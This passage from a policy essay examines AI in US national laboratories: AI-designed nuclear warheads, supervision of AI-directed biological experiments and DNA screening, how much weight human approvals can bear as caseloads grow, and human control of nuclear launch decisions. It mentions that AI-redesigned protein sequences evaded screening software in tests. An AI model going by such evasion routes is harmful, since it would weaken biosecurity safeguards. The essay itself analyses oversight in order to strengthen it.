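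An engineer who has not seen the agent's work should take the test conditions from the original requirements, and someone should hand-check a sample of the meshes (the grids of small cells on which the simulations run). For components whose failure could affect safety, the laboratory should also choose some of the tests without the agent's advice, including a few that go past the expected limits. These precautions would take up a little of the time the agent saved, and would keep the test useful as a separate safeguard.

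### Designing weapons and using them

Williams responds to fears about AI and nuclear weapons by arguing that AI can help to design and build warheads, while decisions about using them belong to the President alone. He is right about the legal authority. A better design tool does not give any machine the power to launch a weapon, and critics who treat every use of AI in a weapons laboratory as a step towards automated war are confusing different risks.

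The separation does much less to answer the worry about an arms race. Williams wants to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned, quickly enough to influence adversaries' decisions. He argues that the ability to field tailored weapons fast will discourage rivals from introducing new ones of their own. By his reasoning, faster design would change other countries' behaviour before anyone uses a weapon, so it can alarm them as well as discourage them.

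He denies that the United States is in an arms race with Russia or China and calls the competition a "capabilities race". This distinction is less reassuring because the capability in question is the rapid production of new nuclear weapons. In Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026), he also compares the project to the Manhattan Project, which alarmed the Soviet Union.

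Mason addressed the critics' argument more directly in his interview. The host, Lindsay Shingler, said that many people expect the new emphasis on building weapons to bring back an arms race, and asked whether more precise, lower-yield weapons might be more tempting to use. Mason found it strange to object to a weapon that would do less unintended damage. He said that any nuclear use would transform a conflict and remain the hardest decision a leader could face. He pointed out that the modernisation programme had not so far increased the number of American weapons, and that during the Cold War the cost of competing eventually helped to make arms control possible.

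These points are reasonable, but Mason's own account of the present is less comforting. Two rivals can be stable once each is sure it could strike back. With three, each may want enough weapons to deter the other two together, and all three can't have that at once. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired, and China has shown little interest in talks. At the OpenAI event, a director added that AI may hide the early signs of a rival's new weapon, and concluded that the only way to avoid surprise was to push ahead as hard as possible. If China and Russia reason the same way, each country will see the others' precautions as evidence of a threat.

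A decent counterargument is that design does not limit the pace of weapons development. In a hypothetical ten-year warhead programme with two years of component design, cutting the design stage to five months would still leave eight years of other work. Factories have to make the parts, and the directors have to certify the result. On this view, AI will change the arms competition far less than Williams hopes or his critics fear.

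That is probably right for the next few years, at least for complete warheads. But a foreign government that sees an 11-foot cone on the National Mall and hears that the work went seven times faster has to decide how much to believe without seeing the certification file. The directors value such displays as a signal. A rival that takes the claim literally may start its own programme in response to a speed that the laboratories have not achieved for any real weapon.

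Faster design could also make the ban on nuclear testing harder to keep. The more a new warhead differs from the ones the United States exploded before 1992, the harder it is to certify from old data. If AI produces an attractive design that the directors can't certify, the government will have to drop it, accept weaker evidence, or test it with a nuclear explosion. A test would give other nuclear powers a strong excuse to test as well.

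## Supervising AI-directed biological work

Building a warhead from a design requires factories, which slows the work, and plutonium is scarce enough to weigh and count. Biological material is harder to track because it grows. A bacterium that divides every half hour can grow from one cell to about a million in ten hours, so a balanced freezer inventory doesn't prove that nobody has taken a sample.

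A biological experiment may also produce harmful information. If it shows which change makes a microbe more dangerous, someone could use the result to do harm even if the microbe never leaves the building.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a November review of experiments that AI systems help to run, separates equipment safety from biosecurity. Equipment safety keeps a robot arm from smashing a tray, but a robot can handle every tray perfectly while carrying out an experiment that nobody should do. Biosecurity aims to keep dangerous organisms, and knowledge about them, away from people who would misuse them. Biosafety is distinct from both and aims to prevent accidental infections and releases.

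Xu and colleagues point out that an interlock can't stop the release of information. When someone copies a file, no door opens and nothing heats up, so a physical device has nothing to sense. A laboratory can program its network to hold a file until a named person signs for it, but the information can still leave by other routes.

### One request, seven checks

Suppose a team at a government laboratory wants an AI agent to design viruses that kill the bacteria contaminating industrial fermentation tanks. This is close to real work. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in August 2026 the journal Science published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

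The table lists the stages the request passes through in the laboratory. The last column combines existing rules with what a laboratory should require where no rule names a person.

| Step | What software can do | Who has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare the plan with the outcomes that federal policy prohibits | The lead scientist, in writing |
| Institutional review | Find similar cases and missing documents | A panel of experts, and an official who certifies the application |
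| Containment level | Look up the usual level for a known organism | The biosafety committee |
| Listed pathogens | Check names against the list and lock out unregistered people | The official responsible for the laboratory's registration |
| DNA order | Screen the sequence and refuse to make it | The scientist who vouches for the order, and a specialist at the supplier if the screen flags it |
| Robot work | Simulate, run and record steps within approved limits | Whoever approved the limits, and an operator who can stop the run |
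| Release | Search results for known warning signs | A named reviewer with no stake in publication |

### Judging the purpose

President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 called for an end to "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways. It also suspended federal funding for borderline work and led to the replacement of two 2024 policies, one on dual-use research (work that could help or harm) and one on synthetic DNA.

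The White House approved the replacement dual-use policy on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order, and published it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that carries a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect different hosts. The policy covers researchers at government-owned, contractor-run laboratories such as Los Alamos, Livermore and Pacific Northwest.

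The fermentation project meets part of this definition. The policy counts a microbe as a biological agent if it can harm any living organism, and bacteria are living organisms. If the agent designs a virus that attacks more kinds of bacteria, it changes the range of hosts. Everything then depends on whether the virus could have "significant negative societal consequences". Probably it could not, but a virus with a very wide range might also kill bacteria that crops depend on. Software can match the plan to the list of outcomes in seconds, but it can't be held to account for that judgement, and the policy assigns it to people:

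1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous.
2. If it may be, the scientist and an institutional panel of at least five experts weigh the risks and benefits.
3. A designated official certifies that the application is truthful, under penalty of law.
4. The funding agency checks the answers and sends potentially dangerous projects to a single national review board.
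5. The board makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable or 30 days in urgent cases.

The board may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health preparedness agency, stresses that each party must attest before funding or work proceeds. A scientist or an institution can lose eligibility for federal research money for up to five years because of a false answer. An AI tool can draft the answer, but it faces no penalty if the answer is wrong.

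Most of these arrangements are very new. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the national board and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their panels. The 2025 suspension of borderline research continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are in place. The funding ban covers only federal money, but institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must also identify dangerous or potentially dangerous research that others pay for and report it to their main funding agency every year. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funds to set up similar oversight. Stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would take an act of Congress.

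The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it uses AI to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an organism.

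That line made sense when weeks of ordering and bench work separated a design from a living sample. In a closed loop, an agent could design a virus in the morning and have a robot start building it in the afternoon. A laboratory should therefore complete the review before it connects a design agent to a robot, and the review should cover everything the agent could instruct the robot to build.

### Containment and listed pathogens

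Biology laboratories work at four containment levels. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching laboratory for organisms that don't normally make healthy people ill, and level 4 has sealed rooms and full protective suits for the deadliest ones. Interlocks enforce much of the containment at the upper levels, for example by preventing both doors of an airlock from opening at once. Choosing the level takes more judgement. A program can look up a familiar microbe, but an organism that an agent has just designed isn't in any table, so the committee has to reason from its relatives and from what the change might do.

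The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer a short list of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes the program as a partial exception to the country's lack of an overarching laboratory biosafety law with enforceable penalties. A list is easy to enforce automatically, for example with a freezer that unlocks only for registered people. But a list can't include an organism that nobody has made yet, which is a good reason for the July policy to assess risk instead of relying on lists of agents.

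### Ordering the DNA

To build the virus, the team needs synthetic DNA, either from a supplier or from a benchtop machine that prints it. American guidance on screening these orders began in 2010 and was voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research money, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes. *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists Department of Energy funding among the kinds covered.

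The May 2025 order gave the White House 90 days to revise or replace that framework. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained the following June that more than 400 days had passed. In October, a stricter standard was due to require suppliers to look for sequences with dangerous functions as well as ones that resemble known threats. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared eleven days before the standard took effect.

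The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Previously, suppliers could vouch for their own software.

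A new benchtop machine must also block any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a true interlock because it applies equally to students, laboratory directors and AI agents. A government laboratory will easily pass a customer check, even if the order came from an agent that misunderstood its task, so the sequence check may be the only one that can catch the mistake. A laboratory can add another check by requiring a scientist's signature before an agent places an order.

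*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes interviews in which biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise to Science. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but worried that a buyer could split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists have other ways to alter DNA.

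The screening software also has to keep up with AI, because a version that passed earlier tests may miss newer designs. In October 2025, a study in Science found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade the software in computer tests. Nobody showed that the designs would have been dangerous, and the software companies distributed fixes before publication.

Private buyers are the largest gap in screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend screening to them, and in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter calling for mandatory rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

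### Letting the robots work

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in an experiment that shows the scale of the supervision problem. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of the reaction ingredients for a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running.

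A reviewer could feasibly approve six rounds of about 6,000 mixtures each, but not all 36,000 mixtures one at a time. For each round, a named scientist could set the permitted organisms, ingredients and quantities, and the software could reject anything else. In the fermentation project, the scientist would also want to see the results of each round before allowing the next, since each round starts from the most successful viruses of the previous one.

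Simulation can catch many mechanical mistakes in advance. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's VERID, which tests every block of commands in a virtual copy of the robot's workspace before the robot runs it. When an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, the simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long.

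But the simulation did not catch an error in diluting coloured dye. The agent was diluting the dye in 11 steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. Dye had settled at the bottom of the wells, so for three of the four colours each step diluted it only 1.4 to 1.5 times. At 1.45 times per step, the last well would be about 60 times weaker than the first sample instead of 2,048 times weaker, so it would hold about 34 times as much dye as the record implied. With a live pathogen, an error of that size could lead somebody to handle a sample with too little protection.

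The agent detected a problem from the measurements and identified poor mixing as a possible cause. A person found the cause by watching the video, and the corrected procedure diluted the dye 1.92 to 1.99 times per step. The example supports measuring what a robot has made before relying on the record. Xu and colleagues also recommend that records link every sample to the one it came from, which is especially useful for material that multiplies.

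### Releasing results and models

The last check before publication is the hardest to automate. Software can search a paper for the names of listed pathogens or for flagged sequences, but it is less likely to detect when a table of harmless-looking measurements, read together, shows how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The July policy directs institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and suggests that journals review potentially dangerous work more strictly than usual.

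Releasing a model trained on the results may require more caution than publishing the paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that the methods developers use to make general chatbots behave safely transfer poorly to biological models. One likely reason is that a model that produces DNA sequences never sees a plain-language request that it could refuse. Researchers are trying to examine the inside of such models to check whether attempts to remove a dangerous ability have worked. Until those checks are reliable, a laboratory should treat the release of a model's weights as irreversible and require someone to sign for it.

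### How far AI takes a beginner

The need for hands-on skill has long been a safeguard, because most people who read about an experiment can't carry it out. Two studies have put novices in real laboratories to test whether AI changes this.

In one experiment, people without expertise followed an AI model's guidance to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, then purified it. Industry has done this benign work for decades. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) reports that the laboratory designed the experiment, OpenAI supplied the models, and an ethics board approved it. The laboratory concluded that AI can improve novices' ability to carry out complex experiments, for good or bad purposes. Its summary doesn't report the number of participants, a success rate or a comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the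 improvement came from AI.

The second study, a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, includes the comparison that the Los Alamos summary lacks. Some of its 153 novices could use AI models, while the others relied on the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough calculation shows that AI could have reduced the chance of success by four-fifths, nearly tripled it, or had any effect in between. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent biologists, but poor evidence that they made no difference. Much stronger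 models have come out since.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from controlled laboratory studies that physical execution and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, are still substantial barriers. However, the research groups SecureBio and RAND read participants' conversations with AI in what appears to be one of these studies and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If incorrect advice, and not just poor manual skill, held participants back, newer models may already have removed part of the barrier.

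An automated laboratory can remove much of the rest, because the robot does the physical work. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) similarly places the greatest risk of misuse where capable agents are combined with laboratories that people can operate remotely. The trial's result therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who runs such a laboratory, and access to the robots needs stricter control than access to a chatbot.

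### AMP2 and OPAL

The Department of Energy is building this kind of laboratory. The Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform, or AMP2, is a newly commissioned automated system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington state for studying microbes that grow without oxygen. Many of these microbes are useful for making chemicals, fuels and materials. AMP2 will contribute to the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), a network of four national laboratories that combines their robots and data. Chris Oehmen, a technical lead, says in PNNL's announcement that the goal is a platform that can "tell us which experiments to do next".

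The stated uses are mostly industrial, and many of these microbes can't grow in air, which provides some natural containment, though some can survive in air as spores. But the agent's goal isn't enough to judge an experiment by. Oehmen, for example, wants to be able to ask for a microbe that grows faster and is more robust. This is ordinary engineering for a microbe that makes fuel, but greater stability in a pathogen is one of the outcomes on the July policy's list. Before accepting such a goal, the software would need to identify the organism in the machine from a label or test that the agent can't change.

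The announcement doesn't mention safeguards. It doesn't list permitted organisms, specify a containment level or explain what an agent may do without approval. The laboratory may well have sound rules for all of these, and federal policy applies to it either way. But one laboratory's rules can't settle who approves an OPAL experiment if an agent at one site requests it and a robot at another carries it out. The simplest answer is that both sites should approve it, and that the site with the robot should always be able to refuse.

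### Should some pathogen data be secret?

Some biosecurity specialists want to act earlier by keeping a narrow class of pathogen data out of open databases. They would restrict new experimental results that link particular genetic changes to dangerous properties, such as easier spread or escape from immunity. Vetted researchers could still work with these data on secure computers, and nearly all biological data would stay public.

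The argument for data controls is that a model can't easily learn what its training data don't contain. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes AI, biological data and manufacturing as three layers that together can turn a digital design into a physical product. DNA screening acts on manufacturing, near the end of that process. Data controls would act near the beginning and would not depend on a supplier recognising a suspicious order. They would have to cover more than the databases, though, because AI can help find the published studies behind database entries and extract their data, as the Belfer Center notes.

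The main objection to restricting this data is that people who develop vaccines or track outbreaks also need it to learn which genetic changes make a pathogen worse. Infectious disease experts have warned that the July limits on research could leave the country less prepared, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Their complaint was about experiments, but restricting data could do similar harm. A ten-day wait for access would hardly matter in a five-year vaccine project, but in an outbreak where cases double every five days, cases would quadruple before the researcher could start.

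Vetting people and computers before an outbreak would avoid most of that delay. The genomes that health agencies use to track an epidemic should stay open. With those two conditions, the restriction seems worth trying for new results. It would achieve much less for data that are already public, because many copies already exist.

Government laboratories would be a sensible place to start because they already have closed networks and staff who decide what is secret. They will struggle with the volume of results, since an automated laboratory can produce thousands before anyone knows which ones matter. A workable rule would be to hold all data from projects that reviewers have marked as potentially dangerous until a named person clears it, and to release the rest after a software check.

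## Keeping human approval effective

A rule that holds data until a named person clears it provides no protection if that person clears everything. Approval is useful only if the approver would answer a bad proposal differently from a good one.

Laboratories should plant errors in some requests to test how carefully reviewers check, because the number of refusals doesn't measure this. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and a reviewer refuses 20. A careful reviewer might refuse the right 20, while one who refused at random would stop an average of only 0.4 unsafe requests with the same number of refusals. A reviewer who approves everything isn't necessarily careless either, since all the requests may have been safe. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests were unsafe, and the laboratory knows this for the errors it planted.

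### What an approver needs

The approver needs to see the case before the action happens and have enough time to check it. Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) that a team of agents can make thousands of decisions between human checks. Reviewing every step would erase much of the benefit of using agents. He wants the system to flag the decisions that need human judgement, and controls outside the agents to pause the work until someone has reviewed them. This approach depends heavily on the system flagging the right decisions, because any decision it classifies as routine gets no review.

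Approvers also need evidence that doesn't come from the system they are checking. When several agents debate a question at length, the supervisor may not be able to tell what they concluded. DeBardeleben proposes a short account that starts with the reason for the request, states what is still unresolved, and links each claim to the measurements behind it. The links are more useful than the summary if the approver opens some of them.

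Approvers have to understand the AI tool as well as the subject, because AI models' performance varies so much between tasks. DeBardeleben cites a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI help can improve office professionals' work on one task and make it worse on a similar one.

Human approval is effective only if a refusal stops the work. Nuclear facilities already formally give certain people the power to stop work, but that power is harder to use once a team has booked an instrument and prepared a sample. A refusal wastes less money if the team asks for approval before anyone commits funds.

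The last condition is that reviewers are not penalized for refusing, which ordinary management can easily undermine. A mistaken refusal shows up within days as a missed deadline attributed to the reviewer, while a mistaken approval may take years to show up, if it ever does. Reviewers who want to avoid trouble will learn to approve. A laboratory can counter this by judging reviewers on the errors they find instead of the cases they clear, and by keeping the project's manager out of their appraisals.

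Strength in one of these conditions doesn't make up for weakness in another. An expert who has a whole day to review a request and full authority to refuse it still adds very little if she sees only the AI tool's summary.

### Sixty cases in a forty-hour week

Suppose a review panel has 40 hours a week and spends two hours on each case, so it finishes 20 cases a week. AI then helps engineers write proposals faster, and 60 arrive each week. If the panel keeps spending two hours on each case, the backlog grows by 40 a week. After ten weeks, 400 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait 20 weeks for review. If the panel instead reviews every case the week it arrives, it can spend only 40 minutes on each.

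The lost 80 minutes will come mostly out of the reviewer's independent work. A reviewer might normally spend 30 minutes reading the draft and 90 checking the original documents, listing the hazards independently and visiting the room. Reading the draft still takes 30 minutes, so the independent work shrinks from 90 minutes to ten.

To compare the possible responses, suppose that one case in 20 is unsafe, that a two-hour review misses 10% of unsafe cases, and that a 40-minute review misses 40%. These rates are invented. Before AI, one unsafe case arrived each week, and the panel approved about five a year. With 60 cases a week at 40 minutes each, three unsafe cases arrive each week and the panel approves an average of 1.2 of them, or about 60 a year, so tripling the caseload has multiplied the errors by twelve.

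| Response | Unsafe cases approved each week | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give every case 40 minutes | 1.2 | Reviewers drop the independent checks |
| Limit intake to 20 cases | 0.1 | Safety repairs have to wait, and teams bundle several changes into one case |
| Sort by consequence | 1.55, of which 0.05 are serious | Somebody files a serious case as minor |
| Triple the number of reviewers | 0.3 | New reviewers lack experience |
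| Let AI screen the cases first | 0.57 if it catches 90% of unsafe cases, 1.65 if it catches half | The screen misses what the drafting tool missed |

Limiting intake gives the best figure because it excludes two-thirds of the proposals, including some that would have made the laboratory safer. Teams then have to choose what to send. DeBardeleben would require them to state in each request for instrument time which uncertainty it would reduce and how either result would change the plan. An AI tool can write that justification too, so a simple cap on the number of requests is harder to get around.

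In the table, sorting cases by consequence leads the panel to approve more unsafe cases overall than treating every case alike, but serious errors fall from 0.2 a week to 0.05. Ten serious cases get two hours each, and the other 50 get 24 minutes each, with an assumed miss rate of 60%. If one serious case in ten is wrongly sorted as minor, serious errors rise only to 0.075 a week. The greater danger is that teams learn to describe their work as minor. Sorting by facts such as the material and equipment would make that harder, as would giving a few randomly chosen minor cases the full two hours.

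Adding reviewers maintains the quality of each review, but training them takes time. If training takes two years and the panel still spends two hours on each case, more than 4,000 cases will be waiting when the new reviewers start.

For the AI screen, the table assumes that the tool selects about 20 suspicious cases for a two-hour review and that the rest proceed without human review. On these figures, the tool must catch at least two-thirds of the unsafe cases to match the hurried human reviews. A screen built on the same model as the drafting tool might not catch that many. It would be safer to let the tool send cases to the two-hour review but never exempt any from human review.

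The most sensible combination is probably to sort cases by consequence, cap the number of serious cases, and use AI only to move cases to a higher category. Minor cases would still get hurried reviews, and the laboratory should admit that those approvals provide less assurance.

### Evidence on over-reliance

The increase in the miss rate from 10% to 40% is a guess. The doctors misled by wrong heart-trace readings in the study mentioned earlier were trainees, so the effect on an experienced reviewer could be smaller. It could also be larger if the reviewer has stopped checking after years of good advice.

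Work on AI agents supports the same conclusion. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in 2026 that the fast, dense stream of an agent's actions can overload the people overseeing it until they approve actions routinely. DeBardeleben relies on their argument. It plausibly explains how approval becomes a formality, but it doesn't provide a miss rate that a laboratory could use in a calculation.

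A laboratory could measure how often its own reviewers miss errors by giving experienced reviewers cases with planted errors. It would randomly assign them either to see the AI draft immediately or to list the hazards first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed errors from 10% to 20%, it would need about 200 reviews in each group. This would take a lot of expert time, but the laboratory would learn whether a simple change in the order of work keeps its reviewers alert.

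### When reasoning is cheap and measurements are not

DeBardeleben thinks a shortage of checking will become normal in science. In October 2026 he asked readers to suppose that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. Hypotheses, code, simulations and analyses would then be plentiful, while experiments, well-supported conclusions and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision would stay scarce. He calls this the "scarcity inversion".

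Mathematics offers an early example of this, because mathematicians can do the whole job inside a computer. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October released 722 of its manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI says the others may contain errors. The slow part is now reviewing the results, correcting them and fitting them into the rest of mathematics. DeBardeleben also cites a public table of record-size networks, in which contributors replaced 192 records in 2026 by 7 October. He cautions that incomplete records make comparison with earlier years difficult and that the burst isn't proof that AI was the cause.

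Physical experiments face a harder limit. In DeBardeleben's example, agents propose 10,000 materials for an extreme environment, simulations cut the list to 40, managers choose six to make, and there is instrument time for only two. If better agents proposed 100,000, the laboratory would still measure two, or one proposal in 50,000 instead of one in 5,000, so the rule that ranks candidates would have far more influence over what the laboratory learns. He wants each ranking rule to have a named owner. He also wants facilities to reserve some time for experiments that could overturn the programme's assumptions, since every candidate on a list can look good while all of them depend on the same mistake.

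He argues that agents can improve the analysis behind a decision, but reasoning can't supply missing measurements, authority or public legitimacy. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and legitimacy have to come from an institution. This is his reply to an objection he raises himself, that choosing and checking are also reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too.

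The reply is convincing about measurements, because even a perfect reasoner can't know how a particular weld will behave after 30 years if the existing data fit several answers. It is less convincing about paperwork. Much of a safety review consists of comparing documents, and a good AI checker should do some of that faster than a person, as long as it doesn't miss the same errors as the drafting tool. The 60 cases in the example might then need far less than 120 hours.

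Someone would still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. DeBardeleben argues that this must be a person or institution because they face consequences for misusing authority, whereas present AI agents can't be held accountable in that way. This explains why somebody has to sign, but it doesn't make the signer better informed. A manager with 40 minutes per case can be punished for a bad approval just as severely as one with two hours. If the laboratory doesn't provide enough time and evidence to judge each case, accountability mainly determines who is blamed.

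One of his proposals is to separate permission to run an experiment from permission to treat its result as evidence. Agents could run low-risk experiments on their own, and people would spend their limited time deciding which results the programme should rely on. This suits a furnace test on a harmless alloy, but not work where the experiment itself is the hazard, such as building a new virus, because a later review can't undo the experiment.

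### Steps kept manual

Reviewers learn to recognize wrong results by producing some themselves. A senior scientist may ask a junior colleague to run a set of simulations and interpret the results, and after enough failed runs the junior colleague starts to notice when a result is odd. If agents run the simulations, the laboratory gets its results sooner, but it may have nobody competent to approve them in 15 years.

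A laboratory director at the OpenAI event had the same worry. The director said that AI tools are extremely useful to people who know what they are doing, but that the only way to learn physics is to work through the problems, and AI can now answer the questions in a doctoral qualifying exam. The director had no solution for the students now leaving high school, who will apply for laboratory jobs in about ten years.

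A partial answer is the manual gate, a step that an organisation keeps manual inside an automated process so that people retain an essential skill. DeBardeleben takes the idea from Richard Mitchell, who drew it from aviation and nuclear control and described it in IEEE Spectrum in September 2026. A manual gate is for practice, so it can go wherever the work is realistic and a mistake does little harm, and it doesn't have to sit at the most dangerous point as an approval does.

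Reviewing some cases without AI need not add much time. Suppose AI cuts a review from two hours to one, so a panel of five people handles 20 cases a week in a total of 20 hours. If they do two of those cases without AI, the total rises to 22 hours, and each reviewer gets about 20 unaided cases a year. That is enough to stay familiar with the documents but perhaps not to learn the job, so trainees should do more.

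Cases reviewed without AI also let the laboratory test its tools. If the AI tool reviews the same case separately, and neither result is shared until both are finished, the differences will show what the reviewer and the tool each miss. The main difficulty is keeping these reviews in place when staff are busy, because an unaided review looks like an hour wasted and a manager who cancels it will see no harm for years.

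### Pressure to adopt

That pressure already exists at the top of the weapons laboratories. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, said at the OpenAI event that they have trained their people to be deliberate and conservative about high-consequence work. She thought there were good reasons for this caution but called it "not really fit for purpose in this environment". A speaker, probably also Budil, said that researchers are far ahead with AI, while the people who run everyday operations are keen but know almost nothing about it. The speaker wanted to speed up the cautious weapons staff by applying "a driving term", the part of an equation that represents an outside push.

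Another speaker credited the point about conservatism to Budil and called that conservatism "appropriately built-in". The speaker also gave a practical reason why weapons staff lag behind in adopting AI. Companies offer the laboratories AI for finance or maintenance every day, but nobody sells finished tools for designing nuclear weapons because there is no commercial market for the weapons. Weapons staff may therefore seem reluctant partly because they have few tools worth adopting.

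The military is pushing in the same direction. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy centred on making it an "AI-first" force.

The directors have a reasonable case, but pressure to use a tool can turn into pressure to accept its output. If a division's leaders have promised a certain level of AI use, a reviewer who keeps sending back AI-drafted analyses makes that level harder to reach. This amounts to a penalty for refusing approval, even if nobody intended one.

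A laboratory can push adoption without this effect if the people who promote the tools have no part in appraising the people who check the results. It can also change how it measures scientific capacity. DeBardeleben calls the volume of model output a poor measure and would instead count the informative experiments a programme chose and the validated conclusions it drew from them.

### The decision to launch

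These conditions are harder to meet when the President decides whether to use nuclear weapons than in any laboratory approval. Nobody can overrule the President's refusal, but the President may have only minutes to decide, and almost all the evidence comes through other people and machines.

In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former officials who worked on nuclear weapons policy, trace American policy on AI in this decision to a sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In it, the United States promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year.

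Presidents Biden and Xi issued a much simpler statement in 2024 about keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who now works at Sandia but spoke for himself, wouldn't call it an agreement, but he values it as a sign that both countries share that intention. Neither can easily check the other, because countries keep their military uses of AI secret.

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include how weapons function, how forces confirm that an order is genuine, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions, according to the text quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Vaddi suggests that "positive human actions" could require a deliberate act by each commander along the chain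 as well as by the President. The section is enacted law, but its title in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, is "Sense of Congress", which usually marks a nonbinding opinion.

A draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, which a Senate committee approved in June, would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to start the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For autonomous weapons more generally, the bill would require that people can supervise the system, intervene, take manual control and see adequate monitoring data. Those requirements cover some of what an approver needs, but they don't specify how much time the person must have.

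The draft is still far from becoming law. By 17 November, the House had passed its own version, but the full Senate had not taken up the draft (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise at the end of the month (Huber, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, 2026). If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire.

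All these texts focus on the decision itself and leave open much of what leads up to it. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft section 1638, explains that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The Senate draft doesn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, although a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The 2022 commitment goes furthest because it includes the word "informing". But an officer who forwards an AI assessment without studying the radar data is still a human in the loop.

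A single approval could also cover many strikes. Vaddi imagines a President approving one overall option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their own targets. The United States has no nuclear delivery system that works like this, and he was thinking some 30 years ahead. The law would still need to specify whether the first human decision is enough.

### Warning and advice

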